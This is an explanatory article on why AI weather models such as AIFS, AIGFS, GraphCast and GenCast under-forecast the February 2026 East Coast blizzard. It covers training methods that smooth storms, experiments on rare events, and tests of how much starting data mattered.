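Diffusion models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, build a forecast by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to the weather that actually followed and teach the network to remove it, given the weather at the start. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. For the city, its first rough estimate would be close to the average of 13.4 millimetres. As the noise clears, the picture looks more like one outcome, so the estimate moves toward either 40 or 2 millimetres. Ideally, about three runs in ten end with the storm. Each stage still uses squared error, but the range of plausible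 outcomes to average keeps narrowing. The method needs more computing than some alternatives. Chalumeau and colleagues count 39 passes through GenCast's network for each 12-hour step, while FGN, the CRPS-trained model behind WeatherNext 2, needs one pass for six hours.

Both kinds of training were in use by the time of the blizzard:

| AI model in February 2026 | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|
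| AIFS Single v1.1 | Squared error | One forecast |
| AIGFS v1.0 | Probably squared error | One forecast |
| GraphCast | Squared error | One forecast |
| AIGEFS | Several sets of weights from a GraphCast-type network | 31 members |
| AIFS ENS v1 | CRPS, in the blended form | 51 members |
| WeatherNext 2 | CRPS | Ensemble |
| GenCast | Diffusion | Ensemble |

AIGEFS is an ensemble, but NOAA's developers did not train it as one. *Understanding Similarities and Differences* (2025) compares an earlier version with GEFS on one winter and one summer starting date. Changing only the starting data had produced too little spread, so the developers also varied the model's weights. Even then, the AI members differed from one another less than the GEFS members did until about day ten, and the AI forecasts were blurrier.

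Some AI storms are still too weak despite better training. Chalumeau and colleagues found weak cyclones in FGN and GenCast, with a range of intensities close to ERA5's, which are also too low. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the training data. Both models kept a realistic relationship between wind and pressure, even though FGN's CRPS training scores each variable at each place separately and does not require them to be consistent.

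### Averages of conventional forecasts

The mean of a conventional ensemble and a forecast from a model trained on squared error are both smooth because they average over possible storms. A single run of a conventional model doesn't do this averaging.

In WindBorne's maps for the February blizzard from six days ahead, the means of two conventional ensembles, the IFS ensemble and GEFS, and one AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, all had what the company calls a "soft, shallow low". A map from AIFS or AIGFS is in this respect closer to an ensemble mean than to a single run of the GFS.

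If AI forecasts are already partly averaged, averaging them again should help less. NOAA's two test cases are consistent with this. The mean of GEFS beat its unaltered run after the first two or three days, while the mean of the AI ensemble was often no better than its unaltered run. The study suggests this may also be because small changes to the starting data have a more regular, symmetrical effect in the AI model. Two starting dates are too few to tell which explanation matters more.

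### How well this explains the February forecasts

The AIGFS forecast from Thursday 19 February is the best candidate for one that averaging weakened. The 18 UTC run predicted far less snow than the GFS, although both started from the same analysis. Snow falling at 1 a.m. on Monday was 84 hours into the forecast, at the end of the range over which NOAA's developers had trained the network to keep squared error low. Within three runs, the forecast rose to 15 to 21 inches. A forecast of the average should rise like this as a storm becomes more certain. In the city example, it rises from 13.4 millimetres at a 30% chance to 36.2 millimetres at 90%.

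However, new observations that moved the storm closer to the coast would have had the same effect. By Friday's 12 UTC run, with the storm still nearly three days away, AIGFS forecast about as much snow as New York got, so any remaining blurring did not prevent a good forecast for the city. The storm's main area of snow was hundreds of miles long, so smoothing would have affected it less than it affected the narrow bands within it.

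The main dispute that week was over the storm's track. According to slides from WindBorne, many operational models put the low too far east, or missed its rapid deepening, until shortly before the storm. The GraphCast experiment suggests that squared-error training had little to do with the eastward error, because retraining changed the strength of storms but not their positions. That evidence comes from tropical cyclones, which follow wind patterns thousands of kilometres wide. A nor'easter that has yet to form depends on smaller disturbances in the jet stream, and a network that smooths out one of them could also get the track wrong. Nobody has rerun this blizzard with the two versions of GraphCast to test this.

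The IFS is a bigger problem for this explanation. ECMWF doesn't train it on squared error, yet The Eyewall found it much too dry, even in a run only six hours ahead, when there was little uncertainty left to average. AIFS, which ECMWF does train on squared error, was wetter and closer to what fell. If smoothing had been the main cause of the dry forecasts, AIFS should have been drier than the IFS.

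The newer kind of training also didn't guarantee a better forecast. WeatherNext 2 forecast no more snow than AIFS in its first run on Friday. If that figure was an ensemble mean, taking the mean reintroduced at the last step the averaging that the newer training was meant to avoid.

Averaging also doesn't explain why the single AIFS forecast had a strong storm on Tuesday morning and none that night. An average changes slowly when the odds change slowly, and the share of AIFS ENS members with a low in roughly the right area barely fell between Tuesday and Wednesday. The single forecast behaved more like one member switching between outcomes. The storm was six days away, twice the 72 hours covered in training, so the network had not been directly trained to forecast the average at that range.

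## Experiments on rare events and on starting data

Averaging in training explains only part of what happened in February, and people at the time offered two other explanations. Yale Environment 360, in an article reposted by ENN, suggested AI models may fail on storms with little precedent. Thompson, the retired meteorologist writing for Blue Hill Observatory, pointed to the starting data, because the disturbance that became the blizzard spent most of the week over an ocean with few weather balloons. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly on other kinds of weather.

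### A model trained without strong hurricanes

One way to test the effect of rarity is to remove a type of storm from the training data and see whether the model can still forecast it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an early AI model that takes little enough computing power to train many times. They use "gray swan" to mean a storm that is physically possible but stronger than any in the training data.

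The researchers started with ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and made four reduced versions. For the first, they removed every moment when a low anywhere in the tropics had a central pressure below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every cyclone of Category 3 or above. This took out a quarter of the data. For the second, they removed a quarter at random but kept all the strong cyclones, to check whether a smaller training set was harmful in itself. The last two versions each left out strong cyclones in only one ocean. They trained five networks from scratch on the full set and on each reduced version, 25 in all, and each network took about a week on four graphics processors.

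The test was 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms (below 970 hPa in ERA5) |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
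| Strong cyclones removed in the western Pacific only | All Pacific test storms strengthened, but usually less than with complete data |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | All Atlantic test storms strengthened, but less than with complete data |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in a day. Networks with strong cyclones in their training data forecast this intensification about a day late, and almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast in every run that Lee would weaken at first, and they kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. They also forecast weakening for storms that began the forecast stronger than any in their training data.

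The usual scores did not reveal this problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others.

The results were more encouraging when strong storms were left out of the training data for only one ocean. A network trained without strong Pacific typhoons could still forecast them to some extent, presumably because it had learned from Atlantic hurricanes. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as a network with complete data. Deep lows outside the tropics remained in every training set but did not help the networks forecast strong tropical storms. Those lows get most of their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while hurricanes get it from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

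Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from ignoring physics. Above the lowest layer of a hurricane, the pull of the pressure gradient roughly balances the effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV .$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $g$ gravity and $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation. The networks trained on complete data predicted strong storms far better than the others, although their forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre in much the same way. The lack of training examples therefore affected predictions of strong storms more than the failure to maintain this balance did.

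This is good evidence that FourCastNet couldn't extrapolate from weak hurricanes to strong ones, but it covers only one older model and one kind of storm. Chalumeau and colleagues later tested newer models and found that FGN and GenCast improved on the IFS ensemble by a larger percentage near tropical cyclones than over the whole globe. However, those models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the results don't show how well they would forecast such storms without having trained on them.

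### Record rain in Dubai

A storm in April 2024 brought Dubai nearly twice as much rain as any storm in the AI models' training data for the area. In ERA5, the average over a box 100 kilometres wide reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and AIFS still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. ECMWF's conventional model also forecast the storm well.

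The AI models could have done this by extrapolating from weaker storms in Dubai or by learning from equally heavy storms elsewhere, which the study calls "translocation". To find out which, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres in 12 hours and left Dubai's own data unchanged. After this training, GraphCast's forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 millimetres. It still predicted the pattern of winds and pressure correctly, and its global scores hardly changed.

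This shows that what GraphCast learns about rain in one region affects its forecasts in another. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because capping the rain trains the network to treat 30 millimetres as the most that storms of this kind produce, so it should then forecast about 30. The hurricane experiment tests extrapolation better because it removed the strong storms altogether.

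AI models can also underestimate storms when their training data include stronger ones. Sun and colleagues examined five storms from 2020 to 2023 that were similar to Dubai's but with more than 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, even though its training data included a storm with 126 millimetres. For Dubai, a third AI model, FuXi, forecast about 25 millimetres five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead. The storm's rarity would have affected both forecasts, so the researchers attribute most of the difference to smoothing.

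### How rare the blizzard was

These experiments suggest that whether a storm sets a local record matters less than whether the training data contain equally strong storms of the same type anywhere. The 37.9 inches of snow in Providence was a record for the city, but AIFS's training data also cover Boston, Halifax, northern Japan and everywhere else that similar storms bring heavy snow.

The training data also include several major storms on the same coast, among them the nor'easters of January 1996, February 2006 and January 2016. The 2016 storm left 29.2 inches of snow in Baltimore and 34 in Harrisburg, according to Monteleone's *Hurricane Hunters gather forecast data on record-breaking blizzard*. The data begin in 1979, so they exclude the February 1978 blizzard by less than a year. The 2026 blizzard ranks ninth in Central Park's snowstorm records, and six of the eight larger storms came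 between 1996 and 2016, within the training periods of both AIFS and GraphCast.

The storm's depth and moisture also had precedents. Sun and colleagues (2025) note that ERA5 contains lows outside the tropics as deep as its Category 5 hurricanes, or below 970 hectopascals, and the blizzard reached about 965. Radar estimates in its wettest areas were somewhat above 2.25 inches (57 millimetres) of water in a day, while GraphCast's training data included more than twice that amount in half a day. Lows that deepened by 41 hectopascals in a day this close to the East Coast may be much less common, and counting them in ERA5 would be a fairer way to measure the blizzard's rarity.

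The best evidence against the rarity explanation is that AIGFS did eventually forecast the storm. A network's weights don't change between runs, so the AIGFS that forecast far too little snow on Thursday 19 February was the same network that forecast 15 to 21 inches on Friday. Its training must therefore have allowed it to produce a storm of that size. By contrast, the FourCastNet trained without strong hurricanes weakened them even when they were already in its starting data. AIFS's success with the Gulf Coast snowstorm of 2025 also counts against the rarity explanation.

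Rarity could still have had a subtler effect, because a network trained on few blizzards may give a blizzard too little weight when the starting data fit either a blizzard or a miss. To test this, researchers would have to retrain AIFS or AIGFS without East Coast snowstorms and forecast this one again. Wessel and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment to learn how much forecasts of extremes depend on similar events in the training data.

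### The disturbance over the Pacific

The starting data did change between Thursday and Friday. The disturbance reached California on 19–20 February, just as the IFS ensemble's forecasts of the low's position began to converge. This timing fits Thompson's explanation.

Much of the weather that shapes American winter storms develops over the oceans, beyond the reach of most balloon stations, according to Audacy's *Hurricane Hunter aircraft take to the skies*. Satellites cover the whole Pacific, but they mostly measure radiation, from which forecasting centres must work out the temperature and humidity at each height. Aircraft provide some direct measurements by releasing dropsondes, small packages of instruments that record conditions as they fall. CW3E, a research centre in California that leads these flights over the Pacific, counted 68 flights and 1,558 dropsondes in the winter of 2025–26.

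One target was a band of moist air that preceded the blizzard, according to Burg and colleagues at WindBorne and elsewhere. The company's balloons also made more than 14,000 vertical soundings over the North Pacific that winter. This gave the region better coverage than usual, but few of the soundings were in the areas that mattered most to forecasts of the blizzard several days ahead.

On 21 February, an Air Force Reserve crew from Mississippi flew a reconnaissance mission for the storm. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much the flight's data improved the forecasts. Those data can't have brought the models into agreement, because the National Weather Service's New York office had already described their agreement at 4:21 that morning.

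Burg and colleagues measured the effect of some other observations by running WM-6, WindBorne's AI model, with all its data and then three more times, each time leaving out either WindBorne's balloons, ordinary weather balloons or one satellite instrument. Each omission moved the average track by no more than 10 to 20 kilometres, though the tracks of single ensemble members moved by up to 70 kilometres. The central pressure changed by no more than 0.15 hectopascals. Leaving out ordinary weather balloons generally had the largest effect on the forecast storm.

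The test's design helps explain these small numbers. The runs began between 18 UTC on Friday and 06 UTC on Saturday, when the disturbance was already over land and the ensembles had the low in roughly the right place. The researchers left out only the last 18 hours of each kind of data, and the model's first estimate came from an IFS ensemble analysis that drew on earlier observations. The test therefore doesn't show how much forecasts made on Tuesday or Wednesday would have improved with better data over the Pacific.

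### One model started from two analyses

Researchers can isolate the effect of starting data by running one model from two different analyses. *HealDA* (2026) reports such a test of an AI system that makes analyses from observations. Its developers ran the same AI forecasting model from HealDA's analyses and from ERA5, using 128 starting times in 2022. Forecasts started from HealDA lost about 18 hours of lead time, so a three-day forecast was about as good as one from ERA5 at three days and 18 hours. After this initial gap, the errors grew at about the same rate.

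If errors grow exponentially, then

$$e(t) \approx e_0\,2^{t/d},$$

where $e_0$ is the starting error and $d$ the time it takes to double. With the doubling time of a day and a half to two days that Garg and colleagues estimated, a loss of 18 hours corresponds to a starting error 30 to 40% larger. A difference of this size between NOAA's and ECMWF's analyses would not be enough to explain February, because the GFS forecast the storm about three days before the IFS did so consistently. But these are global averages. An analysis can be good overall and still have a large error in one disturbance over the Pacific.

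*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) found even smaller differences when it compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather runs started from ERA5 with runs started from ECMWF's operational analysis. Across 30 combinations of model, variable and lead time, the largest difference in skill was 0.843 versus 0.865. Each run was scored against the type of analysis it started from. But ECMWF made both analyses with versions of the same system, so they probably resemble each other more than either resembles NOAA's.

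In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for changes to the starting data that would turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the East Coast in 2012. Small changes were enough, and the resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Nobody can check whether the real atmosphere would have responded the same way.

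### Adjusting the starting data to fit what happened

P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington used a similar method to study how much of a forecast's error comes from its starting data. They run GraphCast, compare its forecast with what happened, and calculate backward through the network to find which small changes to the starting data would have reduced the error. They then make those changes and repeat the process many times.

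The researchers first tried adjusting the starting data for forecasts of the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021. Lytton in Canada reached 49.6 °C during the heatwave, 4.6 degrees above the country's previous record, according to *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025). The adjusted data cut GraphCast's ten-day forecast error in the region by more than 90%. Pangu-Weather improved by a similar amount when started from the same data, which suggested that most of the error came from the starting data, not GraphCast.

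A larger study, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), made this look less certain. It adjusted the data for 732 starting times and reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average. But the same adjusted data improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts by at most 21%, on day four, so many of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

For example, suppose a real disturbance has a strength of 3 and triples to 9. The starting value in the analysis is 2, and a faulty model only doubles it, so the forecast is 4. Raising the starting value to 4.5 makes the forecast exactly right, but 4.5 is further from the true value of 3 than 2 was. Leaving the starting value at 2 and making the model multiply by 4.5 also gives a perfect forecast. The corrected forecast alone is therefore not enough to tell how much of the original error came from the starting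 value and how much came from the model.

A second model can narrow this down. If it multiplies the disturbance by 2.5, its forecast improves as the starting value rises from 2 to 3.6 and gets worse above 3.6. This value is a better estimate of the real disturbance than 4.5, but it is still too high because both models make the disturbance grow too slowly.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) applied this idea to 36 starting dates in 2017. Adjusting only the starting data reduced GraphCast's error measure over ten days by 79%, and adjusting only a small part of the network reduced it by 76%. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting data only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast.

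| Changes applied to the forecast | Without the Pangu-Weather check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, starting data only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same starting data | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, starting data and network | not given | 75% |

The percentages in the table are reductions in the error of the pressure pattern several miles up. With the check, GraphCast's improvement from adjusting the starting data alone fell by more than half, while Pangu-Weather's forecasts got better. The adjusted data were therefore probably closer to the real atmosphere, though faults shared by the two models could still have affected them. Vonich and Hakim warn that a method that is given the outcome can fit it for the wrong reasons.

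Finding starting data that would have led AIFS or the IFS to forecast two feet of snow from the blizzard would not prove that ECMWF's analysis was wrong. The same data would also have to improve other models' forecasts and, ideally, agree better than the analysis with observations not used to produce the data.

### Swapping the analyses

The most direct test for this storm is to run each of the four main models from the other centre's analysis as well as its own. Researchers call this a transplant experiment and have long done it with conventional models. Half of the necessary forecasts already exist:

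| Model | Started from NOAA's analysis | Started from ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GFS | Made in February | New run |
| AIGFS | Made in February | New run |
| IFS | New run | Made in February |
| AIFS | New run | Made in February |

If all four models forecast the storm better from NOAA's analysis than from ECMWF's, ECMWF's starting data were a large part of the problem. If the GFS did well from either analysis and the IFS did badly from either, the cause was mainly in the models. Both could also have contributed, for example if an error in ECMWF's analysis grew quickly in the IFS but not in AIFS.

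Nobody appears to have published this experiment for the blizzard. Part of it would be easy, because an AIFS forecast takes only minutes and ECMWF has released the weights. Almeida and colleagues have already run AIFS ENS from ERA5. The conventional models would need far more computing and some technical work to make them accept each other's data.

A fair test would also need the same swaps on several dozen ordinary days. ECMWF trained AIFS partly on its own analyses, and NOAA trained AIGFS partly on its own, so either model might do worse from unfamiliar data even when those data are more accurate. The extra runs would show how large this effect usually is. For the blizzard itself, the test would need runs from every starting time between 17 and 19 February, preferably as ensembles, because a single forecast could produce or miss the storm by chance.

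According to Vonich and Hakim, earlier transplant experiments generally linked persistent errors to the model, and errors that varied between cases to the starting data. The IFS was too dry even six hours ahead, so it would probably have stayed too dry if it had started from NOAA's analysis. Its track might have improved more, but some of the track error would probably have remained, because AIFS ENS placed the low correctly much more often from the same starting data as the IFS.
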